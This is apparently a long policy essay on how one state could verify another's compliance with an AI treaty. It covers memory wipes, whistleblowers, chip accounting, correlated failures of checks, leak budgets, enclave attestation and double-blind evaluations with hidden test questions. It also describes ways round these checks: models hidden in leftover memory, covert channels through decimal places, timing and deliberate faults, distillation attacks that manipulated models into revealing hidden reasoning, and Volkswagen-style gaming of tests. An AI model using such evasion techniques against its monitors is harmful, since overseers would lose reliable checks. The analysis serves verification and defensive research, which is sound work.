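*Memory Wipes*, by samdorey, reports early tests by the engineering firm Amodo Design. Sending random data to a whole rack would take two to three hours, so the firm has each machine generate the data from a short starting number. A could then try to keep only that number and compute the answers on request. To prevent this, the firm makes each value depend on a long series of earlier hashes. The processors in Amodo's test could compute about 41,000 hashes in the one millisecond allowed for an answer, but recomputing a missing value would take at least 65,536.

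Amodo first tried this on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobby computer, and wiped over 1,900 of its 2,000 megabytes of memory as well as an attached disk. It then measured speeds on a server with H200 chips and used them to estimate that wiping the memory of one compute tray in Nvidia's larger GB200 system would take about 43 minutes. Wiping 15 terabytes of disks as well could take more than 24 hours, because the test disk slowed from an advertised 4,000 megabytes a second to an average of about 160. Amodo corrected its first published wipe times, which had left out part of a security requirement, and has not yet published times for the questioning phase.

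A monthly wipe would take up about 0.1 percent of A's computing time without the disks and 3.3 percent with them. But B can't leave the disks out, because a hidden one-terabyte model would fit on one of them. Amodo is considering whether data centres could keep storage separate from the computing trays. B also has to wipe all connected machines at the same time, or A could move the model from one to another.

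Some memory has to hold the wiping program. samdorey expects this to be less than one gigabyte per system. That is too little for a large model, but a thousand trays with a gigabyte each could together hold a one-terabyte model. B would therefore have to prevent A from using this remaining memory, or show that A couldn't reassemble the model unnoticed.

### People who know about the violation

A's staff may know about hidden work that none of these instruments detect. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence as three separate layers of verification. They think any one of these could verify compliance alone if fully developed, but they say the reliability of such methods is unclear.

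Large AI projects give B many possible sources. Baker and colleagues counted 287 names on the published contributor list for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1 percent chance of telling B within a year, the chance that at least one does is 95 percent. With 30 people, it is 26 percent. A would try to reduce both the number of people who know and the chance that each tells B, by choosing a small, loyal group and watching them closely. Baker and colleagues also expect AI to take over more of the engineering, so that fewer people need to know about a violation.

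A whistleblower program has to protect people whose phones and computers A may be monitoring. Baker and colleagues suggest that A regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building that B has secured. Every visit would last the same amount of time so that whistleblowers wouldn't stand out. Employees could read the declarations about their own work on a supervised computer, with the screen hidden from both sides' representatives. An employee who doesn't know of any violation might still notice that a declared project never existed. Rewards or asylum could encourage people to speak.

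Interviews can reveal inconsistencies that employees did not mean to disclose, but a well-prepared group may be able to lie convincingly. Intelligence agencies don't need A's cooperation. The International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies.

Harack and colleagues are more doubtful about using intelligence to check computing, because it gives little reliable detail about what a rival's machines compute. They see more potential in cooperative checks on AI hardware. The two positions are partly compatible, because a source can reveal that A has a secret training project without knowing much about what it computes. But if three engineers occasionally use a registered model for a forbidden purpose, B is unlikely to have a source among them. Sources are therefore most useful for detecting large projects. B could start recruiting them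 before any new hardware is ready.

### Data centres that A never declared

People are also one of B's best sources on data centres that A has left off its list. Builders, maintenance staff, guards and suppliers may know about such a site, even if they know nothing about AI.

B can also account for chips across the whole country by adding up the accelerators that A has made or bought, then subtracting those at declared sites and those that inspectors have seen destroyed. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. If B lost track of 1 percent of 2 million chips, A could put 20,000 into a hidden site. Serial numbers, inspections and cameras can help B follow new chips from the factory, but chips sold before the agreement would be harder to find.

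Electricity use gives B another clue. If each accelerator needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, 20,000 of them need 30 megawatts. Satellite images, including infrared ones, might show the power lines or the waste heat. Many ordinary factories use that much power too, so B would still need an inspection to learn what is inside. Inspectors could also visit declared sites during construction to check for hidden rooms.

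Baker and colleagues regard satellite images and public information as supplements, because A could build underground, underwater or inside what looks like another kind of facility. A could also divide the work among many small sites. Harack and colleagues assume that training across many sites will become possible with little loss of efficiency, so an agreement would have to cover small data centres too. Ten sites with 2,000 accelerators each would need only 3 megawatts apiece and be much harder to spot from above. Tracking chips would still work, and so would relying on whistleblowers, since A would need staff at all ten sites.

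### When several checks fail together

B's chances look much better if it combines these methods. In an example from Harack and colleagues, the chances of evading two checks are 20 percent and 5 percent, which gives a 1 percent chance of evading both. But that result holds only if the checks fail independently.

Now suppose both checks rely on the same list of power cables, and there is a 4 percent chance that A has connected a cable that isn't on it. In that case, both checks fail. The chances of evading each one are still 20 and 5 percent overall, but these now include the 4 percent. If there is no such cable, the chances are about 16.7 and 1.04 percent, and the checks fail independently. A's chance of evading both is then

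0.04 + 0.96 × 0.167 × 0.0104 ≈ 0.042

or 4.2 percent, about four times as high as the simple product. B couldn't discover this by testing each check separately. Adding more checks that depend on the same list would never bring the figure below 4 percent.

Several of the methods share weaknesses. Power measurements and chip-hour accounting both depend on B having metered every cable and on replay to establish what the declared work was. A small, loyal and closely watched team makes whistleblowing, interviews and human intelligence all less effective. B would gain more from combining a technical method with one that depends on people than from adding another electrical sensor.

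One check can also make another harder to evade. To fool the sensors, A would probably need specialists in hardware security, and one researcher told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 of them, including graduate students. Suppose that in the example, A has a 20 percent chance of keeping the project secret from B's human sources and a 5 percent chance of fooling the sensors. If fooling the sensors takes 50 extra people, each with an independent 1 percent chance of talking, A's chance of keeping the secret falls from 20 to about 12 percent. Its chance of evading both checks is then about 0.6 percent, rather than the 1 percent from multiplying the original figures.

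## What a verifier could learn from an evaluation

Every check that might expose hidden work also brings State B's software, sensors or inspectors close to State A's secrets. A therefore needs to know what B could learn from an evaluation besides the agreed answer.

A's secrets vary enormously in size. The weights of a large model take up about a terabyte, and anyone who copies them has the model. The model's 10 trillion tokens of training data take up tens of terabytes. The algorithms A uses to build and train models might fit into a few files of code, but Harack and colleagues suggest that they could be the most sensitive part of a declaration because they contain many of A's discoveries. Customers' requests contain personal and commercial secrets, some only a sentence long. A military secret can be even smaller, such as whether the army uses a certain model.

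### How secrets can get out

Evaluation code can leak A's data most directly by copying it into the results. Suppose B's program reports a model's score on a biology exam to eight decimal places. The first two could give the true score, while the other six encode about 20 bits of the model's weights. A can look for such tricks by inspecting the code before it runs.

Inspecting the code helps less if the evaluation's honest answer is itself a secret. In an example from Harack and colleagues, B uses its secret test content to find out whether A's model can recognise a particular camouflage pattern on military hardware. If the model fails, B learns how to hide its tanks from any of A's weapons that rely on that model. A yes-or-no answer is enough to reveal this, even though the program copies nothing.

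Other answers are harmless individually but revealing together. A might not mind B knowing whether its training code uses one well-known technique, but with 50 yes-or-no tests, B could learn which of 50 techniques A relies on and skip the experiments A needed to choose them. B can only test for ideas it already has, so A's most original methods are safer than its choices among known ones.

B can also learn from results that never arrive. As *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out, B's computer could deliberately give a wrong answer when it finds something interesting in A's data. The two sides' computers would then disagree, which would block the result, and B would notice that it was missing. The timing of a result can also carry information. If B can distinguish 1,024 possible arrival times, the timing of each result carries up to 10 extra bits, whatever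 the verdict.

Sensors produce far more data than a verdict contains. A probe that takes a thousand 16-bit readings of a chip's current every second collects about 170 megabytes a day. Cankaya's draft cites a demonstration by Hausenloy and Li in which an AI inspector used readings of power, utilisation, memory, clock speed and temperature to classify jobs as training or inference and to estimate the size of the model. The draft lets B receive only an alarm from the radio and sound sensors that guard the site.

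No human assessor could memorise a terabyte of weights, but many could remember an algorithm, and nobody can wipe their memories. Harack and colleagues would let an assessor send out only one bit per judgement. They also suggest banning assessors from working for any state or major AI company for some years, because an assessor could still reveal what they learned years later.

### Counting the leak

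A can limit what B learns from verdicts without knowing what B is after. If each verdict can take k different values, n verdicts carry at most

n × log₂ k

bits. A yes-or-no verdict carries at most 1 bit. A thousand verdicts with four possible values carry at most 2,000 bits, or 250 bytes. This holds even if B's code is malicious, provided that nothing except the verdicts gets out. Arms-control researchers built a system called CIVET on the same principle. It analysed sensor readings from nuclear warheads and showed inspectors only a "go" or "no-go".

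*Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) applies the formula to an AI auditor that reads an organisation's private files inside protected hardware. The auditor may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error", and a filter blocks everything else. With 40 questions per session, the party asking them receives at most 80 bits. The prototype only emulated the protected hardware, and its auditor sent material from the files to an outside commercial model for analysis. The 80-bit limit doesn't cover what that model's provider could see.

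The table shows how many yes-or-no answers B would need to learn each item, if every answer gave B one new bit. The last column assumes 3,000 verdicts a day, the number of daily checks in the earlier examples.

| What B wants to learn | Answers needed | Time at 3,000 a day |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a model recognises one camouflage pattern | 1 | 29 seconds |
| Which of a million possible values is correct | 20 | 10 minutes |
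| A 256-bit encryption key | 256 | 2 hours |
| A page of text (3,000 characters) | up to 24,000 | 8 days |
| A one-terabyte model | 8 trillion | 7 million years |

A limit on volume therefore protects A's large files but not its small secrets, because any limit that lets B do its job also lets B collect 20 well-chosen answers.

Rowstron argues that 80 bits are too few to reconstruct a 256-bit key. That is true for a single session, because B would still have 2¹⁷⁶ possibilities to try. But four sessions could carry 320 bits, so A has to count the bits across all sessions.

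These figures are worst cases. If 999 out of 1,000 checks pass, B can predict nearly every verdict, so 3,000 honest verdicts carry only about 34 bits on average. B learns more only if it can influence the verdicts or choose questions whose answers it can't predict.

### Questions that build on earlier answers

B can choose its questions better if it sees each answer before asking the next one. Suppose B wants to know how many requests A's army sends to a model each day, and the number is below a million. B asks whether it is above 500,000. If the answer is no, B asks whether it is above 250,000, and so on. Each answer halves the range, so 20 questions are enough to find the exact number. With a fixed list of 20 evenly spaced thresholds, B could only narrow the number to a range of about 48,000.

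A fixed list of questions can also reveal all 20 bits if B asks for each binary digit of the number, starting with whether it is odd or even. But B would find it hard to explain why a treaty inspector needs to know those digits. Adaptive questions can each look reasonable, and A may only recognise what B is looking for from the sequence. A fixed list also gives A time to study all the questions together before answering any.

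Banning adaptive questions would make some checks much harder. Rowstron warns about this kind of search, but the system needs adaptive questions to work. An AI agent acting for the verifier breaks a broad question into narrower ones and chooses each one after seeing the last reply. When Rowstron had the system audit its own code, the agent asked 49 narrower questions to answer six broad ones, more than the suggested limit of 40 per session.

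B's random checks of A's records avoid the problem because earlier results don't influence a joint random draw. For targeted checks, the states could agree that B names all of a day's targets before it sees any of that day's results. B could still adapt from one day to the next, but the 20-question search would take 20 days instead of 10 minutes.

### What models' answers have already given away

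Commercial AI services show how much outsiders can learn if they receive full answers instead of verdicts. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. A competitor can also do it without access to the stronger model's weights.

In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using its Claude models in this way (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September it was accusing seven Chinese labs, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That month the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) issued a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese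 companies. They named six companies that they said had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

The accusers all have an interest in the matter, and outsiders can't check most of the details. The advisory also places DeepSeek's distillation between late 2024 and mid-2025, but its list of sources includes Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. The claim that distillation works is much less doubtful, since the companies use it themselves.

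Five billion tokens come to roughly 20 gigabytes of text, about 2 percent of the size of a one-terabyte model. Distillation can pass on valuable abilities with far less data than a copy of the weights would take, though it doesn't reproduce the weights themselves. Sending out 20 gigabytes at 3,000 bits a day would still take about 146,000 years, so distillation poses little risk to A if only verdicts leave the evaluation environment. The risk is greater if B's experts may take sample answers home, because a single answer of 500 tokens can carry up to 8,500 bits, over four times as much as a thousand four-valued verdicts.

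A model's written reasoning is especially valuable. Many models work through a problem in text before they answer, and OpenAI warned that this text can reveal information that the final answer leaves out. OpenAI hides the exact text from customers, but in September 2026 its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described how outsiders had manipulated its models into reproducing it, without breaking any encryption or entering a database. OpenAI linked part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026).

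*Combatting adversarial distillation*, which OpenAI published that November, gives further reasons for guarding exact reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) summarises an experiment in which smaller models were trained on programming and defensive security tasks. Models that learned from exact reasoning did better than those that learned from summaries. OpenAI has also made the reasoning harder to extract. In its own tests, attacks that tried to recover reasoning from earlier prompts succeeded 54 percent of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 percent against GPT-6.2 Astra.

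O'Shei objects that customers need to see the reasoning, because it often shows the first sign that an automated process is going wrong. The same conflict could arise under a treaty. An example rule in Cankaya's draft would require developers to keep their models' reasoning open to monitoring. To check compliance, B's software would have to read some of the text that A most wants to protect.

If A already sells access to a model, B can query it as a customer, so B may learn little more from an evaluation. The risk of exposing secrets is greater for unreleased and military models, which B can't otherwise query.

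### What a leak budget would have to specify

A leak budget is the agreed limit on how much information B may gain from verdicts and faults. Cankaya's draft says there is practically no tolerance for leaks to the Verifier, but does not specify what budget, if any, would be acceptable for technical failures and retries.

The states would first have to list every possible outcome of a check. B learns something even from "unsure", an error message or no answer, so each of these counts towards k. The limit also has to cover all of A's sites over a long period, including checks that B repeats after a failure. If B's allies also inspect A, they and B can pool their answers, so A has to count the allies' answers too. Sensors and human assessors need separate limits, because the formula for verdicts doesn't cover them.

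Cankaya's draft counts each deliberate fault as one bit and calls for an agreed fault rate above which A would become suspicious. But if B's computer can choose which check to spoil, the fault's position also carries information. With 3,000 checks a day and at most one fault, there are 3,001 possible outcomes, or 11.6 bits. If the states tolerate up to three faults a day, B can gain about 32 bits a day.

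A would leak much less if the evaluation environment released one daily verdict for all 3,000 checks together. When every check passes, B can draw the same statistical conclusion as before from 1 bit instead of 3,000. But equipment faults can make a check fail even when A follows the rules. If this happens in one check in a thousand, only about 5 percent of days will have no failures. The states could let a day pass with up to 10 failures, but this would make small violations much harder to detect. If 0.1 percent of A's records broke the rules, the daily verdict would be a fail on only about 4 percent of days. With separate verdicts, B's sample would include at least one of those records on 95 percent of days, and B could ask for an investigation.

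For small secrets, the agreement also has to specify which subjects B may ask about. A question about camouflage should be off limits even if B has not used any of its budget.

### Rounding and noise

Rounding reduces the leak without making any answer false. An exam score from 0 to 100 with two decimal places has 10,001 possible values and carries up to 13.3 bits. Rounding to a whole number lowers the maximum to 6.7 bits, and reporting only pass or fail lowers it to 1. The pass mark must stay fixed, because B can recover the full score in 14 attempts if it may repeat the exam with a different pass mark each time.

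Random noise is less useful for verdicts. If the evaluation environment reversed 10 percent of yes-or-no answers at random, B could ask the same question five times and take the majority answer, which would be right more than 99 percent of the time. The environment could store its first answer and repeat it, but B could then rephrase the question. The noise would also cause an honest Prover to fail about 300 of its 3,000 daily checks.

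AI auditors already produce some noise. Rowstron audited the code behind 21 scientific papers, then repeated the audits, giving the verifier's agent the wrong paper each time. Three of the questions were about the quality of the code. The code was the same in both audits, but 18 of the 63 answers to these questions changed. Most of these seemed to be borderline cases. Extra noise would make such answers even less useful to B.

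The US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI advise companies to defend their commercial services in a related way, by subtly altering answers when they suspect distillation. But the agencies also report that the Chinese companies test the answers for such countermeasures. State A couldn't use this defence under a treaty, because secretly altering the answers would defeat the purpose of the evaluation.

Noise works better for statistics about many people. If B needs to know roughly how many of A's customers asked about a certain subject, adding a random number of a few dozen to a count in the millions barely changes the count but makes it hard for B to tell whether any one customer is included. Noise would not hide a fact about the model itself, such as whether it recognises a camouflage pattern. Both states would also have to generate the random numbers together, since a state that chose them alone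 could use them to send a message or falsify the count.

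## Inspecting the evaluation before it runs

A leak budget can't protect a secret that fits into a single bit. To protect such a secret, State A has to know what State B's evaluation will do before letting it run on A's data. Harack and colleagues therefore want both sides to inspect the code first, and they assume that A can always refuse an evaluation after reading it. The states would still have to agree on what to conclude from a refusal.

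Harack and colleagues note that Microsoft and Huawei already let government officials read sensitive source code in closely controlled rooms. Under a treaty, A's engineers would read B's program and look for tricks such as a delay that depends on A's data. These are easier to find in short programs made of separate modules, so Harack and colleagues suggest strict coding rules. If the rules fix what each module may receive and return, A can limit what a module does even without seeing inside it.

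B has good reasons not to show A everything. For example, if B's program searches A's training code for hidden passwords that lock a model's abilities, and A reads the program first, A can write a password mechanism that the search misses. Harack and colleagues expect "a kind of dance", in which the two states keep proposing ways to check the code without giving away their secrets, but they concede that they don't know where it would end.

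### How a chip shows which program is running

Inspecting a program achieves little if somebody can swap it afterwards. Confidential computing guards against this with an enclave, a protected area that the machine's operator can't look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. Suppose A wants to bring in an encrypted model and B a set of encrypted questions, and both have approved a program that puts the questions to the model.

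1. The chip needs a key of its own. Its maker burns secret numbers into it, and the chip derives a private signing key from them. The maker also publishes a certificate for the matching public key, so anyone can tell a genuine chip's signature from a forgery.
2. The machine measures its software as it starts. Each layer hashes the next one before handing over control, from the firmware up to the evaluation program.
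3. The chip signs these hashes, together with a fresh random number that A or B has just sent it. This signed statement is an attestation.
4. A and B each check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they approved. If everything matches, they encrypt their data so that only this enclave can read them, and send them in.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, write the third step as

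σ = Signₛₖ(H(code), nonce)

where σ is the attestation, sk the chip's private key, H a hash function and the nonce the random number. Without the nonce, somebody could load a different program and send A an old attestation from a time when the approved program was running.

A and B also need to be able to turn the readable source code into the same program, bit for bit. Otherwise they can tell from the hash that the software hasn't changed, but not which software it is. They can't rebuild the lowest layers, which run the chip itself, because the maker keeps that code secret.

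A valid attestation identifies the program, but A's engineers still have to judge whether the program is safe. Trask and colleagues give the example of software that leaves remote login switched on. An administrator could then log in and change the code after the chip has signed the attestation.

Both states may also have code they don't want to show. A's program for running its model contains trade secrets, and B may want to hide how it analyses the answers. Trask and colleagues propose that each side black out the sensitive lines. A tool in the enclave would then check that the hidden lines use only functions on an agreed list, such as those that add or multiply tables of numbers. None of these functions can send data out of the enclave or put it where another program would send it out.

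This stops hidden code from opening a connection or copying A's weights to a disk. But multiplication and addition are enough to compute almost anything from A's data, and the hidden lines still contribute to the agreed result. A would know that B's code can affect only a pass-or-fail verdict, but not what is being tested.

### Trials with real secrets

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the first test of these enclaves between two organisations. The non-profit OpenMined ran it in 2024 with the UK's AI Safety Institute and Anthropic. In place of their real secrets, the partners used GPT-2 (an old public model) and five rows of a biology dataset. A researcher wrote the evaluation using mock data, and both organisations then approved and signed all the code.

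With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files and running the program took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the rest reaching agreement. Rival states would presumably need much longer than partners who want the test to succeed. The trial also left the model's architecture visible, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would matter for A's models.

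In August 2026, Google announced a trial in which outsiders tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights it doesn't publish. AVERI, an AI auditing institute, used questions that no model had ever processed, from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute brought its own. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators couldn't see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) suggest in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that this protection is particularly important for sensitive tests, such as those by government bodies.

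The evaluators still had to trust Google in ways that a rival state probably wouldn't accept. Gemini relied on Google's own functions, and replacing them with open ones would have taken too much engineering, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all the code. AVERI knew this and agreed to go ahead. Outsiders also couldn't rebuild the operating system bit for bit, because each build includes private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation, which in a treaty would be like B accepting A's word about which program A's machine was running.

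The trial used a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and A's one-terabyte model would need at least 13 of them. Speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle to using more chips. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells confidential computing, reports that in a test by the organisation Pour Demain, examining a model's internal workings inside enclaves added 33 to 38 percent overhead. The model had about 744 billion parameters and was spread over eight chips. Tinfoil puts the usual overhead of Nvidia's protection at 5 to 7 percent and attributes the rest to the inspection tools. But a larger cluster creates new leaks. According to the report on the 2024 trial, the timing of messages between chips could reveal details of the model.

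Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly broken the protection of such chips by tampering with the hardware, so neither state could safely trust a machine that the other can open unobserved. Another prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (2025), includes the firmware in the measurement so that users can stop trusting a version once someone finds a flaw in it. This only helps with flaws that both states know about. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that existing AI chips may not withstand attacks by well-resourced states, and Harack and colleagues assume that a great power with unrestricted access to the hardware can defeat any controls built into it.

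The chip's maker is a further problem. Trask and colleagues say the protection holds as long as the machine's operator and the chip's maker don't work together against the user. A company can usually accept the risk that they will. But Nvidia, Intel and AMD are all American, so if B is the United States, A has to consider that B might pressure the maker. Baker and colleagues call for thoroughly vetted, openly published designs for the security parts of AI chips, but these designs would take time to reach the leading products.

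Until then, the states would have to rely on physical security. Harack and colleagues suggest monitoring the chips from the factory until they are running in the jointly guarded facility. Only the machines that run the evaluations need this protection, so the states could watch a few hundred chips closely instead of the 200,000 at A's site.

### Why the questions have to stay secret

Even perfect hardware and fully inspected code would leave B's test questions hidden from A. In the Google trial this was the whole purpose. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, argue that a good evaluation has to protect both the owner of a model and the evaluator. They define the problem with sets. P is what a party wants to keep private, and R is what it requires from the other. With A as the owner and B as the evaluator, the two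 have a mutual privacy problem if

P_A ∩ R_B ≠ ∅ and P_B ∩ R_A ≠ ∅

In words, B needs something that A wants to hide, and A needs something that B wants to hide.

Their main reason for hiding the questions is that a developer who knows them can prepare for them. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Volkswagen scandal. Software in the company's cars detected the official US emissions test from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It ran the emission controls properly during the test and weakened them on the road. Volkswagen could hardly have written it without knowing the test procedure in detail. An AI developer may not even need to detect the test automatically, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and keeps control of the system.

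Questions can also leak by accident. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on test data. A good test of whether a model can help with biological weapons may also contain dangerous information, which B wouldn't want to give A or anyone else.

Bucknall and colleagues find that current practice protects the owner much better than the evaluator. Outside evaluators usually send their questions through the owner's service and must trust the owner's claim that it keeps no record. Because these tests are voluntary, an owner who dislikes the evaluator's terms can refuse to take part. Several proposals for more secure audits also favor the owner, since they let it see the whole audit.

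Evaluators have reasons to be more open with the owner about their tests. Anthropic said after one outside audit that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known more about their methods. Bucknall and colleagues reply that the owner could instead tell the evaluators more about the model. The evaluators may then waste time rediscovering what the owner already knows, but they keep their independence. Secret tests are also hard for the public to judge, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest accrediting evaluators and keeping only the more sensitive tests secret.

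Their argument fits companies better than rival states. They assume that an owner may have no explicit need to read the questions and mainly wants to know that the evaluators are following the rules. State A does need to read them, because a hidden question could be a probe like the one about camouflage.

A could first commit to its model by giving B a hash of the weights, and B could then show A the questions. A could no longer train the model on them, and it could refuse the test if it found a probe. But B could use each question only once, and A would get to read the dangerous biology B has collected, so B would rather have someone or something else check the questions.

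### A biology test with hidden questions

Suppose B declares a test of 1,000 short-answer questions on ten listed topics in biological risk. Each correct answer scores one point, and a model that scores more than 600 fails because it knows too much. A can read the scoring code, but the questions and answer key are secret. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping the infrastructure open and the test content secret in this way.

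B has slipped in five questions that only a model trained on A's secret military vaccine research could answer. Five points would rarely decide the verdict in a normal test, so B makes 600 of the other questions easy enough for any model to answer correctly. For the remaining 395, B puts wrong answers in the answer key, so any competent model loses those points. A's model scores exactly 600 and passes, unless it can answer at least one of the five. B therefore learns from the single pass-or-fail bit whether A trained the model on the secret research.

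Harack and colleagues list five approaches to checking an evaluation that its target can't see. They haven't tested any of these approaches and suggest them for further work.

The simplest check is to let people from a neutral state read the questions inside the facility. They would soon notice 600 trivial questions and 395 wrong answers. Five probes hidden in an otherwise honest test would be harder to find. A reviewer who reads 50 questions at random has a 23 percent chance of seeing at least one of the five, and would have to read about 450 for a 95 percent chance. The reviewer may also see a probe without recognising it, since a question about vaccines looks normal in a biology test and only A knows which facts are secret. Both states would have to trust the reviewers.

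Public checking programs avoid the problem of trust because both states can read them. One program could compare B's list of answers with textbooks. Another could give the test to several open models of known ability. A genuine test would separate the weak models from the strong ones, but on B's rigged test they would all score about 600. An open AI model could also sort the questions by topic, provided it can reply only yes or no. This limit matters because Duddu and He found that models running in enclaves can still reveal their private inputs in what they write.

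Because the checks are public, B can run them in advance and revise its test until it passes. It could even try out wordings that fool the AI model, although this is harder if the facility picks the model at random from several at the last moment. Harack and colleagues accept that a skilled state could get around public checks, and argue only that doing so would take some effort.

In this example, the public checks miss the five probes but make them much less useful. If B has to use honest questions for the other 995, the probes matter only when A's model scores between 596 and 600 on the rest. Even if B chose the difficulty perfectly, so that the model had a 60 percent chance of answering each question correctly, the score would still vary by about 15 points either way, and the probes could decide the verdict only about one time in eight. B also couldn't tell from the verdict whether this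 was one of those times.

Several states could also develop their own secret tests and checks and compare the results. If three other states' biology tests pass A's model and B's test fails it, the states have a reason to look more closely at B's test. B can't rehearse against the checks because they are secret. But honest tests with different questions will sometimes disagree too, and B's allies may want to learn about A's vaccines as much as B does. The comparison also can't reveal a probe that leaves the verdict unchanged, and each new secret test could expose A to another probe.

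The facility could also replace random parts of the test and check whether scores change. It might swap 500 of B's questions for open ones that the states have written together on the same topics. A weak model that can answer 30 percent of real biology questions would score about 600 on B's rigged test. After the swap it would score about 450, with 300 points from B's remaining questions and 150 from the open ones. On an honest test of similar difficulty, it would score about 300 both times. Running this comparison on public models would avoid exposing A's model to further tests.

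Swapping works well against a test that is rigged throughout, but five probes in an otherwise honest test change the score by five points at most, which is well within normal variation. Swapping can also raise false alarms, because models may have seen the open questions during training and so do better on them than on B's secret ones, even if B is honest. Harack and colleagues add that the method needs a very precise declaration of what the test is supposed to do.

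The last of the five relies on surprise. B declares the purpose and structure of its test and commits to the questions with a hash. The other states then reveal the programs that will check it. B can no longer change the questions, so it must either let a program run that might expose it or refuse a check that is obviously harmless. Harack and colleagues expect either outcome to embarrass a cheat. An agreement could also require B to submit the same questions to any checks the states develop later, so a dishonest test would remain at risk of exposure.

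Each of these checks surprises B only once, because B can prepare its next test for every check it has seen. The other states would have to keep writing new checks. To catch the five vaccine questions, a check would have to look for A's vaccine research, but A can't include that research in a program it is about to show B.

### Who checks the checker

A could keep that program secret. It would run inside the enclave, compare B's hidden questions with A's list of military secrets, and report only whether it found a match. Only A can write this check, since nobody else knows what to look for.

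But now B has the same problem A had. A's hidden program could be checking for something else, such as whether the test asks about a certain pathogen. If it does, A can train its next model to appear ignorant of that pathogen. One yes-or-no answer reveals little about 1,000 questions, but A could run a different check every time B submits a test. B will want to check A's checker, and the program that does this would have to contain the topics B wants to hide. A would then want to check that program. Harack and colleagues call this the "Who watches the watchers?" problem, warn that the chain of checks could be infinite, and leave a robust solution to others.

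The chain of checks continues only as long as each new check contains secrets. Public programs end it because both states can read them, and so do checks that are revealed after B has committed to its questions. Swapping in open questions also adds no secret program. But none of these methods can be used to look for a secret that only A knows. Neutral reviewers could look for it if A told them the secret, but then both states would have to trust reviewers whom nobody checks. Comparing several states' secret tests makes the chain longer.

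The states could also stop after one hidden check and accept the small leak. If A may run its program only once for each test, A learns at most one bit about B's questions each time. That may be reasonable for B to accept if A would otherwise refuse the test.

A cryptographic method called cut-and-choose, which Harack and colleagues don't list, would let A look for its own secrets without a hidden program. B writes ten complete tests and commits to all of them, and A commits to its model. A joint random draw then selects nine tests that A may read in full. If A finds nothing suspicious, the facility runs the tenth without showing it to A. If B has put a probe in just one of the ten, A has a 90 percent chance of reading it and can refuse to go on. If B has put probes in two or more, A is certain to see at least one.

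This ends the chain but leaves a one in ten chance that a probe gets through. B also has to write 10,000 questions to use 1,000 of them. If A wanted to cut the risk to one in a hundred, B would have to write 100,000 for every test. A can study the unused questions before it trains its next model, so B can't use them again. For dangerous biology, B may not want A to read them at all. The method is better suited to subjects where questions are harmless and easy to write.

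## Controlling what leaves the evaluation environment

Even if State A approves every line of State B's evaluation program, the computer running it could still leak A's data. B's computer might contain a hidden radio transmitter or a chip that doesn't match its published design. B could also attack through software. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models, working unaided, had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. However, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error had given the models extra access. A should therefore assume that B can take over any complicated computer that handles A's data, and ensure that even a compromised computer can send out only the agreed verdict.

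*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* proposes a way to do this in which neither state has to trust the other's chips. Each state relies on its own computers, and the two sets check each other. The only parts both states have to trust are optical ones, such as glass fibres, which are simple enough to inspect. Cankaya chose this approach because arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that two rival states would both trust, with very little success.

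### Nuclear information barriers

Inspectors can check that a container holds a nuclear warhead by measuring its radiation. The full measurement would also reveal a lot about the warhead's design, so the owner won't let them see it. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, analyses it and shows inspectors only the conclusion.

Engineers have built several information barriers. The CIVET system ran jointly written software on hardware simple enough for both sides to examine completely, and showed inspectors only "go" or "no-go". A similar system, TRIS, used custom hardware that could only analyse a compressed version of the radiation measurement. In 2009, Britain and Norway practised a whole inspection together. Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a mock weapon, and British inspectors checked it with a jointly designed barrier. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium.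 Nothing about the cobalt was secret, so the exercise tested the procedure more than the barrier's resistance to spying.

Both sides still had reason to distrust the box. The warhead's owner fears that it will store or transmit the measurement, and the inspectors fear that it will show "go" whatever is in the container. If the inspectors bring the box, the owner won't let them take it home after it has measured a warhead, so they can't examine it later for tampering. If the owner supplies the box, the inspectors have even less reason to trust its result.

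Designing the box together helps only if both sides can confirm that the chips inside match the design. Researchers have shown how a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by changing the trace chemicals in its silicon, without adding or moving any circuits. Even an electron microscope would probably not reveal the change. A review quoted in Cankaya's draft found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

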